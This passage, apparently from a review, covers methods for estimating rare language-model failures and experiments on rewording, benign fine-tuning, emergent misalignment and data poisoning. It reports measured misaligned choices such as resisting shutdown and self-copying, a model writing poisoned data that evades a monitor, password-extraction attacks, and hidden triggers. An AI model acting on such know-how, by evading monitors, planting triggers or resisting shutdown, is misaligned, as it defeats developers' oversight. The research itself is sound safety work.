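Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely an assistant was to choose a misaligned action under the worst system prompt. For this, they varied the system prompt instead of the user's question. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, which varied in tone and level of detail, for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine. Each assistant answered multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about the assistant copying itself elsewhere.

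The average error was 0.05 in probability, against 0.12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned choice more likely than not, and in those cases the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on scores averaged over groups of ten questions. Jones and colleagues warn that the questions were few and synthetic, and that a model's choice between two listed options may not reflect what it does when it acts freely.

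The last experiment used the forecasts to choose how to spend a fixed testing budget, either on many attacks written by a cheap model or on fewer, better attacks written by an expensive one. The forecasts picked the more productive model 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

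### Ten points and an assumed shape

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that ξ is zero rather than estimating it, and ten points are too few to check that assumption. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses the standard result that an estimate of ξ from k values above a threshold has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. For ten values and a true ξ of zero, this is 0.32. The formula is only rough for so few values, but it implies that ten points from a Gumbel tail could easily look like a heavy tail or a bounded one.

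Small differences in ξ greatly change the forecast. The next table extends the worked example's two measured points, 10^-6 for 100 queries and 10^-4 for 1,000, using three different tail shapes.

| Shape of the tail in ψ | Worst query in 10,000 | Worst query in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, ξ = −0.3 | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Gumbel, ξ = 0 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Heavy, ξ = 0.3 | 1.7% | 44% |

Each of the three shapes is within one standard error of its neighbor in the table, but at 100,000 queries their forecasts differ by a factor of 400. Estimating ξ from the same ten points would not help, because the estimate would be too noisy. Assuming a value for ξ reduces variance but may introduce bias. Hydrologists make the same tradeoff when they assume a constant risk.

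Some evidence suggests that ξ = 0 is a reasonable guess on a suitable scale. Zhou used a classifier to score the toxicity of four open models' continuations of 30,000 prompts, with each score s a probability between 0 and 1. On that scale the tails looked very heavy, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, because the most toxic answers piled up against the upper limit of 1. On the log-odds scale, ln[s/(1 − s)], which has no limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. This supports the Gumbel-tail method only indirectly, because the scores measure the toxicity of single answers, not elicitation probabilities.

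The same experiments show that a small sample can easily mislead. With 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 values above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The smaller sample had passed a standard test of fit. Zhou calculates that reliably comparing two models whose ξ differs by 0.1 takes at least 31,000 prompts for each model.

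Forecasts can be far off even when the tail is perfectly straight. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) calculates that, for a deployment 20 times the size of the test, chance alone gives the ten-point method a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 3.2σ. In the worked example, σ is 0.18 and the worst query in 20,000 should have a probability of 0.4 percent. A forecast off by the typical error would give 0.007 percent if too low, or 4.6 percent if too high. The best possible use of the same ten scores would only halve the mean squared error.

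Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the method is biased upwards when the tail is straight. It places the top scores at fixed positions that are, on average, less extreme than their true positions, so the forecast rises too fast. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the value expected for 4.6 times as many queries. This bias may partly explain why only 34 percent of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The bias is a poor substitute for a deliberate safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points and on how far the line is extended, and a curved tail can cancel it.

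### Kinds of query that the test missed

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. But many lakes in summer have a thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken only above that layer would not reveal it.

The equivalent for a language model is a rare kind of query that is much more likely than the rest to get a harmful answer. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick and gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such queries. In that case, the ten highest scores and the fitted line would be the same as in the worked example. The developer would forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries would get a harmful answer 1.7 percent of the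 time, and that the return period was 750,000 queries. In fact, the worst query would get one 50 percent of the time, and a failure would occur about once every 20,000 queries. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the sample contains no queries that use the trick.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts could be far too low on real queries. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder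 to predict.

This test was demanding because the line was based on only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the figures come from the deployment size at which each model did worst. But larger samples don't necessarily make the forecasts accurate. For a similar score on a larger set of WildChat prompts, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The tail bends in different directions at different depths, so a line that fits one part may not fit the next.

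The queries in the original experiments were probably easier to forecast. For each topic, Jones and colleagues generated all 100,000 queries from a single set of instructions, so the test and the simulated deployment drew on one fairly uniform source. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the regular pattern may depend more on how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset than on how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a line fitted to one collection of prompts is of little use for forecasting failures on another, even for the same model.

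Angell and colleagues showed that extrapolating the tail works when the sample is representative, which is the easier half of the problem. They estimated elicitation probabilities for 7,725 harmful queries, used a random 30 percent to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent, and got close agreement. But the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so the random split put rewordings of almost every original in both parts. The test therefore contained nearly every kind of query that the "deployment" did. The deployment was also only a little over twice the size of the test.

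### Refitting the line after a change

All these forecasts apply to a fixed model whose test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but they did not study shifts in the distribution, which could happen if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested one such shift in a game where users try to extract a password that the model was instructed to keep secret. When the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and the deployment contained the others, the forecast's squared error was 4.5 times as large as without the shift.

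They also changed the model. Their main proposal is to fine-tune a model until the straight line accurately predicts its worst failures, which deliberately reshapes the tail. After the gentlest version of this training, the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, but the highest probability of an offensive opening word on toxic WildChat prompts had fallen about fiftyfold. An ordinary update isn't aimed at the tail and may move it less. Still, the tail can change a great deal in a model that seems the same in everyday use, so a line fitted before an update can't be trusted after it.

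In an earlier training run, the forecasts improved and the offensive words almost vanished, but only because the models had started to answer nearly everything with asterisks. A score that tracks failures in one version of a model may stop tracking them in the next.

Pacifici and colleagues model extremes that change over time by letting the frequency of extreme losses vary from year to year while keeping the shape of the tail, ξ, constant. If an AI update worked the same way, it would make every high score more common by the same factor c. The Gumbel-tail line would then shift without changing its slope, so the developer would need to estimate one number instead of two. With c = 10 in the worked example, the new model's worst query in 10,000 would be as bad as the old model's worst in 100,000. The reshaped tails in the fine-tuning experiments are a reason to doubt that updates are usually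 this simple.

Jones and colleagues propose instead to keep refitting the line during deployment. The highest elicitation probability so far would measure how close the model is to a failure, and the developer would use the line to forecast how much longer the model could run at low risk. This has a big advantage over a forecast made before release, because after a million queries the developer only has to extend the line to two million, and its assumed shape hardly matters over such a short distance. Refitting would also let the line follow gradual changes in what users ask.

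Forecasting from live queries would require estimating their elicitation probabilities by running each query through the model many times. The forecast uses only the ten highest scores, so the developer could stop early on queries that look safe. Before releasing a new model, the developer can score the old queries again and fit a new line.

Refitting is least useful against a sudden new trick. Suppose again that one query in 10,000 starts to use a method that works half the time. By the time ten such queries have arrived, enough to fit a new line, about five will have succeeded. If the method works only 1 percent of the time, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the ten will succeed, in which case the developer gets a warning before any harm is done. Continuous refitting can therefore catch a weakness that grows slowly, but a trick that works well from the start will probably cause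 a failure before refitting detects it.

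## Estimating rare failures by sampling them more often than they occur

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by sampling from a distribution in which the failure is common, then correcting for the change in distribution. Unlike extrapolation, this method produces actual failures.

Suppose a model gives the answer x with probability P(x). The tester draws answers from a substitute, the proposal distribution G, and gives each one an importance weight:

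w(x) = P(x)/G(x)

An answer that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the model does therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. If h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, the estimated failure rate from N draws is

(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ)

Suppose the failure has a probability of 10^-6, and the proposal produces it in 10 percent of draws. If the proposal makes every form of the failure more common by the same factor, 100,000, then each failure has a weight of 10^-5. Out of 1,000 draws, about 100 fail, and the estimate is 100 × 10^-5 / 1,000 = 10^-6. Chance variation in the number of failures gives a typical error of about 9.5 percent. Plain sampling would need about 110 million draws to get the same error.

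The estimate is right on average for any proposal that gives every possible failure some probability, but its accuracy depends heavily on the proposal. A formula in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, gives the relative standard error as

√{ [(1 − r) + V] / (rN) }

Here r is the share of draws that fail, and V is the variance of the failures' weights after dividing them by their average. In the example, r is 0.1 and V is zero. A proposal that greatly raises r can still be useless if it also raises V.

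### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose that the model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 0.5 × 10^-6, and that the proposal produces only one of them. The proposal still produces a failure in 10 percent of draws, but each failure has a weight of 5 × 10^-6, so the estimate is 0.5 × 10^-6, half the true rate. Because every failure has the same weight, the tester still calculates an error of 9.5 percent. Drawing more samples from the same proposal would reduce the calculated error, but the estimate would stay near half the true rate.

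If the proposal produces the second kind of failure once in a million draws, the estimate is unbiased again. But if testers each make 1,000 draws, 999 out of 1,000 testers will never see that kind of failure and will report about 0.5 × 10^-6. The remaining tester will see it once, with a weight of 0.5, and report about 5 × 10^-4, which is 500 times the true value. The average of these reports is correct, but every report is wrong. The true relative standard error is about 1,600 percent.

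Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't prove that a proposal covers unseen failures. They also avoid judging estimators by mean squared error, because a single huge overestimate can dominate it, and a modest number of repeated runs may not include such an overestimate.

Long answers make the problem worse. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal makes each of 200 tokens 3 percent less likely than the model does, the answer's weight is about 440.

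### Varying the requests

A failure can be rare because few requests trigger it, or because a particular request triggers it only occasionally. The first kind requires a sampler that draws different requests, and the second requires one that draws many answers to the same request.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early study of requests. Wu and Hilton fed random strings, such as English words or fragments of computer code, to three very small language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a chosen token became the model's top choice for the next token. For each model and type of string, they picked 256 tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion strings, according to a reference run of 4.3 billion strings. Each method then had 65,536 model runs to estimate the probability, too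 few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

Wu and Hilton's proposal distributions favored strings that pushed the model toward the chosen token. This is similar to red teaming. They point out that any search for attacks can become an importance sampler, as long as the tester can calculate how likely the search was to produce each input. Without that probability, a successful attack shows that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs.

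They also tried methods that can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. These methods use the model's activations, the list of numbers that makes up its internal state just before it chooses a token. The main one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input string with the second part from another. Combining n recorded states this way gives n² artificial ones, so 65,536 states would give about 4.3 billion. The estimated probability of a given token is the share of artificial states from which the model would output that token.

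Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but Wu and Hilton describe a case in which it can't work. In their example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, so an importance sampler would estimate its probability as zero, even though anyone can calculate the probability immediately by treating the output as random.

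Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the ranking depended on how they scored the errors. Wu and Hilton's score can't handle an estimate of zero, so they had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, the importance samplers often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, because they had found no strings that triggered those events.

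The original score also penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the score is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which comes to 6.7 if the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 if it is ten times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition does well on this score because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. On scores that treat the two errors about equally, a new method from Parulekar and Liu usually did better. A developer therefore has to decide how much worse an underestimate is before choosing between the two methods. Parulekar and Liu also note that the reference values are unreliable for the rarest events. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion strings contain only about four instances of it, which gives an error of 48 percent.

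Their new method uses splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more likely steps. Suppose a failure has a probability of 10^-6 and a score measures how close each run comes to it. The tester makes 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and uses them to generate 1,000 new runs that score at least as high as the worst of those 100. The tester then repeats this with each new batch. If a tenth of the runs in the sixth batch are failures, the estimate is 0.1^6 = 10^-6. Ideally, these 6,000 runs give an error of about 23 percent, and plain sampling would need 18 or 19 million runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because runs generated from the same parent resemble one another.

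Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations, where small steps are easier to take than in text. Their score is the chosen token's lead over the strongest alternative. But some of the activations the search visits may not correspond to any possible text, and the method depends on fitting a distribution to the activations. On strings of hexadecimal digits, a poor fit in the tail produced some severe underestimates.

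Splitting can also work when only the tested model's answers are available. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RARETRAP, a method that turns a short list of random numbers into a prompt, using the vocabulary of a second language model. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, so the search can move from bad prompts to worse ones. They used it to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write far too much, testing ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the open models, they also estimated how often a prompt makes the model repeat itself endlessly. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations.

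Eshra and colleagues stress that these figures are not failure rates in deployment, because real users don't pick their prompts this way. Changing the second model changes the prompts and therefore the estimates. The method is better suited to comparing models, including old and new versions of the same model, on a fixed distribution of prompts.

Answer length gives splitting a natural scale, but many failures have no such scale because the answer is simply right or wrong. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* studies right-or-wrong errors on templates for school mathematics problems. Its method draws problems at random, finds which names and numbers appear in the failures, makes those more common in the next batch, and repeats. This works because the failures are highly concentrated. On one template, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from problems in which two-sevenths of the golf balls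 were blue.

The method also draws some problems from the original distribution. If these are a tenth of the draws, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the extreme weights in the earlier example.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling. For another model and template, it needed only 3.7 times fewer, or 16 times fewer when the final answer was a majority vote over more attempts. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, which are easier to target. The estimates also distinguished between models that looked equally good. On one template, two models with more than 99.9 percent accuracy had error rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent.

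However, the method updates its proposal only when a batch contains failures. The study excluded combinations of model and template with too few observed failures, and the error rates it did estimate were mostly between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, well above the one in 100,000 (0.001 percent) in its title. The method is therefore good for estimating how often a known failure occurs, but poor for finding new ones.

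### Varying the answers to one request

For a single request, we want to estimate its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues first showed how much a single answer can mislead, by putting 313 harmful questions to five open models. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the most likely answer was harmful on 1.6 percent of the questions. After 10,000 random answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions and Qwen to 64 percent.

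Angell and colleagues sample answers from a version of the same model altered to give harmful answers more often, blended with the original to limit the importance weights. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but they resemble the original model's failures less. The researchers therefore define a family of these blended models and use a small part of the questions to choose the one that should give the least variable estimates. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from plain sampling would have a 95 percent chance of containing no failures.

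The reference values limit what this comparison proves, because they came from 10,000 plain answers per question. That many answers contain one failure on average if the probability is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out questions for which the 10,000 answers contained no failure. A question with a true probability of one in 100,000 therefore stays in the comparison only if a failure turned up by chance, which makes its reference value at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are far lower still, such as 5 in a trillion for one question put to the model Phi-4, and 10,000 answers can't confirm or refute them.

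Even so, the saving matters for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, who mostly had to use the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues based their forecasts for unseen rewordings on estimates that covered harmful answers in any wording.

Yang and colleagues went much further into the tail, to events with a probability of 10^-9. To confirm such a probability to within 10 percent by plain sampling would take about 100 billion answers, so they chose events whose probability they could calculate more cheaply. Most of their events were that a given token appears somewhere in an answer. Instead of waiting for the token, they added up the probability that the model gave it at each step until it first appeared:

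Σ P(token at step t, given the text so far)

The average of this sum over ordinary answers equals the probability of the event, and every answer contributes to that average, even one in which the token never appears. The reference values for the rarest events had errors of about 1 percent.

They tested more than 300 events on two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. The proposal was again a copy of the model, which an algorithm altered to make the event more common, with a penalty for concentrating on a few easy ways to produce it. For single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of building the proposal. With 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates of such events typically fell within a factor of 16 of the truth. These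 estimates are rough, but 128 answers from plain sampling would almost certainly not include the event at all.

This is the strongest check of any of these methods at such low probabilities, but it tested an easy kind of event, because the algorithm could target the token directly. Harmful advice can take many forms, and Yang and colleagues say the penalty can't recover any that the signal guiding the search misses.

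Other methods use the original model instead of building an altered one. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut an answer at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and then accept or reject the change depending on whether it makes the answer more extreme. Repeating this many times gives a chain of unusual answers. The model's probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the tester needs only the model's completions.

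Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. For comparison, they drew about 4 million plain completions using a similar amount of compute. The chains produced text much harder to read than anything in that sample, including stories that had broken down into one syllable repeated dozens of times. No independent check confirms the estimated probabilities of such text, and some of the estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the chains. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

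A third way is to sample only from the original model but continue some answers more often than others. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses many answers partway and groups them by how likely each seems to end in a failure, judging by the model's internal activations. It then copies the ones that seem most likely to fail and drops some of the others. If 10 of 1,000 half-written answers look dangerous, the tester could continue 500 copies of those and 500 of the rest. Each dangerous copy would then count for 0.01/500 of the total, and each of the others for 0.99/500.

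Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however one forms the groups, but this again concerns the average over many repetitions. If the grouping puts dangerous beginnings among the harmless ones, most runs will find no failures.

The next table compares six of these studies.

| Study | What varies | Access needed | Rarest events studied | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
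| Wu and Hilton | Requests | Internals of the model | 10^-9 | 4.3 billion plain samples |
| Parulekar and Liu | Requests | Internals of the model | 10^-9 | The same samples |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Requests | Answers only | About 10^-4 | Stored answers to about 100,000 problems per template |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Model weights | About 10^-4 | 10,000 plain samples per question |
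| Dorman and colleagues | Answers | Answers only | Rarer than one in 4 million | About 4 million plain samples, none in the far tail |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | Model weights | 10^-9 | Sums of token probabilities |

The studies that verified estimates for the rarest events used small models and simple events, namely single tokens. The study of harmful answers verified its estimates only down to about one in 10,000. An outside tester without access to a model's weights has even fewer options.

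### Sampling compared with extrapolation

Climate scientists have compared the two approaches directly, on a problem where they could also find the true answer. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) studied week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest using PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model that runs fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers. They kept the climate constant, so each heat wave had a fixed return period.

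They gave each method about 400 summers of simulation. Plain simulation gave accurate return periods up to about 50 years. To extrapolate, they fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the highest temperatures. The resulting range contained the true values, but at return periods around 10,000 years it was up to four times as wide as the range from their best sampling method. It also depended strongly on which 400 summers they used for the fit.

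Lancelin and colleagues used a sampling method called splitting, in which they copied the simulations that seemed to be heading for a heat wave and ended others at regular intervals. The standard version chooses which simulations to copy by their current temperature. That works for a hot season, which builds up slowly, but today's temperature is a poor guide to a heat wave several weeks away. The standard version missed important routes to extreme heat, and its curve went flat beyond return periods of about 100 years, as if temperatures had an upper limit. Someone who saw only that curve could mistake the tail for the bounded type.

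They then replaced the score with a forecast from an AI weather model trained on 100 years of PlaSim output. With this guide, splitting gave accurate return periods up to the limit of the reference simulation. For a 10,000-year heat wave in the Midwest, it was more than 100 times as efficient as plain simulation. In France, the gain in accuracy peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. The reference is itself noisy for events this rare, since its 50,000 summers contain only about five 10,000-year heat waves.

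When Lancelin and colleagues ran the AI weather model by itself for 50,000 summers, its estimates of return periods were wrong even for heat waves that come every few decades. It could still guide the splitting, because it only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim supplied the probabilities. Similarly, a tester of language models can use a crude warning signal to direct the search, as long as the signal doesn't miss a whole class of failures.

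Extrapolation gave a wide range that included the true value, while splitting gave a much better estimate or a wrong one, depending on the guide. A tester who can't judge the guide has reason to run both methods. If the sampled rates flatten out well below the extrapolated ones, the guide may be missing something.

AI testers have one advantage over climate scientists. PlaSim only imitates the weather, but testers can sample answers from the same language model that the public will use. They can't sample next year's requests this way, because those come from people and no simulator can generate them with known probabilities. It is therefore sensible to estimate each request's elicitation probability by sampling and to extrapolate across requests, although extrapolation is unreliable when a new kind of request appears.

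### Reusing the samples after an update

All these estimates are for a fixed model, set of inputs and judge. When one of these changes, the tester can sometimes reuse the old samples.

A new judge can rescore the saved answers. Liu and colleagues note that the estimate from a weighted ensemble remains unbiased when the definition of the event changes, but a proposal built for the old definition may fail. For example, if the old judge didn't count dangerous medical advice as a failure, the proposal wasn't built to produce any.

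If the mix of requests changes, the tester can recalculate each saved request's weight from its new share of traffic, but only for requests that the old sample covered. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every request that could arrive, partly to detect a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in training. If no request is more than 1,000 times as common in use as in such a test, a failure rate of one in a billion in the test means a rate of at most one in a million in use. This is one reason to care about probabilities as low as one in a billion.

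A new model changes the probabilities of the answers themselves. If Q(x) is the new model's probability of a saved answer x, the new weight is

Q(x)/G(x)

The tester only needs to run each saved answer through the new model once to find its probability, with no new sampling or judging. In the first example, 100 of the 1,000 saved answers were failures with a weight of 10^-5. If the update makes all of them twice as likely, their weights double and the estimated failure rate rises to 2 in a million.

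Usually the update will change some answers more than others, and this costs accuracy. The effective sample size, which Yang and colleagues use to monitor their proposals, measures the loss:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same, and falls toward one when a single weight dominates. Suppose an update changes the probability of each token by a random factor, typically about 10 percent up or down. These factors multiply over an answer of 300 tokens, so 100 saved failures have an effective sample size of only about 5. If the typical change is 20 percent, a few of the largest weights determine the result.

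A tester can notice a low effective sample size, but can't tell from the saved answers that an update has introduced a new kind of failure. Suppose the update doubles the rate of the old failures and also introduces a new one that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The old model practically never produced the new failure, and neither did a proposal made by altering the old model, so the saved answers don't contain it. The tester would still estimate 2 failures in a million, when the true rate is 102 in a million.

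Averaging the new weights over all 1,000 saved answers, including the harmless ones, would not reveal the gap. The expected value of that average is 1 if the proposal covers everything the new model can say. Here it would be 0.9999, and the random error in the average would be far larger than the missing 0.0001.

The tester can fix this by adding fresh answers from the new model. About 30,000 of them would have a 95 percent chance of including the new failure, and the tester could then build a proposal that covers it. In the meantime, the tester could use the saved answers to keep track of the old, rarer failures. But if the new failure occurred once in a million answers instead, the saved answers would still miss it, and 30,000 fresh ones would have only a 3 percent chance of including it.

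## Experiments that change the model, the wording or the surroundings

In theory, a seemingly small update could multiply the rate of a rare failure a thousandfold or leave it unchanged. To find out what happens in practice, researchers change one thing, keep the rest fixed and measure the failure rate again. They have changed the wording of requests, the model's training, the data fed to a safety filter, and the other AI agents working with a model.

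### The same question in other words

Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of their harmful questions 25 times each. The rewrites kept the meaning and used no tricks, much as different users might ask the same thing. The researchers then estimated each version's elicitation probability with their importance sampler and found that rewording could change it by several powers of ten. The table gives two examples, a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

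| Question | Model | Original wording | Most dangerous of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 |
| Gender | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| Xenophobia | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

The first row implies a 300-million-fold increase, but that number is unreliable. The second figure, 0.0015, is the highest of 25 estimates, so it would look high even if wording usually mattered little. The first figure is far too small to check. If 10,000 plain answers contained no failures, we could only conclude that the probability was below about 3 in 10,000, and 0.0015 is five times that.

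Other rows are more convincing. Angell and colleagues checked the rewrites with the highest estimates by sampling answers directly, and the results agreed with the importance sampler. Even if Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to the original xenophobia question 3 times in 10,000, the worst rewrite would be more than 600 times as likely to produce one. That rewrite mainly reordered the sentence and replaced "attitudes" with "beliefs".

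Wording affects return periods because users phrase the same question differently. Suppose the 25 rewrites of the gender question are equally common, and Phi-4 fails on the worst of them with probability 0.0015 and never on the others. The average failure rate is then 6 × 10^-5, or about one in 17,000. A tester who sampled only the original wording would report one in 200 billion, and sampling more answers to that wording wouldn't correct the estimate.

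Rewording also undermines the reactor engineers' correction for a changed mix of demands, because the same question can have a different chance of failure when it is worded differently. A company that puts its own template around every request changes the wording of all of them, so its failure rate could differ from the developer's even if its customers ask about the same things.

### Harmless training data that weakens refusals

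Companies often fine-tune a model on examples from their own business. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that this can weaken a model's refusals even when all the examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and later work as showing that 100 harmless examples can be enough.

In their own experiment, they trained the model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. A second model rated the safety of its replies. They also measured how far the weights had moved in the direction of a copy trained on harmful data. In the first phase, this distance grew from 0 to 6, while the safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the rating fell to below 1. A developer who had tested at the end of the first phase and extended the trend would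 have expected little further damage. Because the rating doesn't measure how often the model fails, it can't be converted into a return period.

The effect also appears in somewhat larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same Dolly data, then gave them harmful requests without any jailbreak. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, substantially higher than before the fine-tuning. When the researchers pruned some weights before the same training, the averages were 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15.

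Other experiments found much less damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on ordinary harmless data left refusals largely intact in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but harmless data designed to weaken refusals did weaken them. One comparison used two harmless training sets that contained the same added words and answers, arranged differently. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 5 percent of 520 harmful requests after training on one set and 69 percent after training on the other. The researchers trained only one model on each set, and they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. These limitations would justify ignoring a difference of a few points, but the 64-point difference is too large to dismiss.

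This result makes it harder to rely on a track record of harmless updates. Two training sets that look almost identical can have very different effects, so it is hard to know which updates to compare.

Image generators have the same problem. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned them on harmless pictures and found that their safety measures often broke down while the images stayed as good as before. For most of the stronger safety measures, training a small add-on did less damage than retraining all the weights. They also checked their automated judge against three people on 250 images. It flagged 10 percent of the safe images as unsafe and missed 11 percent of the unsafe ones. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in safety, but the judge would flag one in ten images even from a generator that never produced an unsafe one.

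Could a developer find out in advance how well a model will withstand fine-tuning? Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test of the model's answers can guarantee it. A toy model shows why. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by two weights, so that its output is

w₁ · w₂ · x

The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 give the same output for every x as w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, because the product w₁w₂ is the same. But one small step of ordinary training changes that product by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore changes the second model about 50 times as much, a difference no one could have predicted from the outputs alone.

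Bakman and colleagues extend this to neural networks and show that a single training step on harmless data can make a model produce any chosen forbidden answer. They also built language models that passed standard safety tests and failed after one such step. They had to train the models specifically to do this, so their work shows that such models can exist but doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Still, a developer who wants to know how a model behaves after fine-tuning has to fine-tune a copy and test the copy.

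### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could also make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which both the question and the bad content of the answer lie outside the subject of the training. It also notes that the reported rate depends on the training data, the model and the training setup, so developers have no standard rate to apply to a new update.

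Developers screen training data partly to prevent this, but screening can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

Testing each set of data separately can also miss the effects of combining them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading test, all under one unusual system prompt. Under that prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7 percent of the time, about as often as before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7 percent under the unusual prompt but stayed the same under an ordinary one.

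The researchers got a much larger effect with a harmless habit, answering in German. A model trained on one dataset alone never answered ordinary questions in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples to that dataset, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when the user gave one particular name, and never when the user gave a different name or none.

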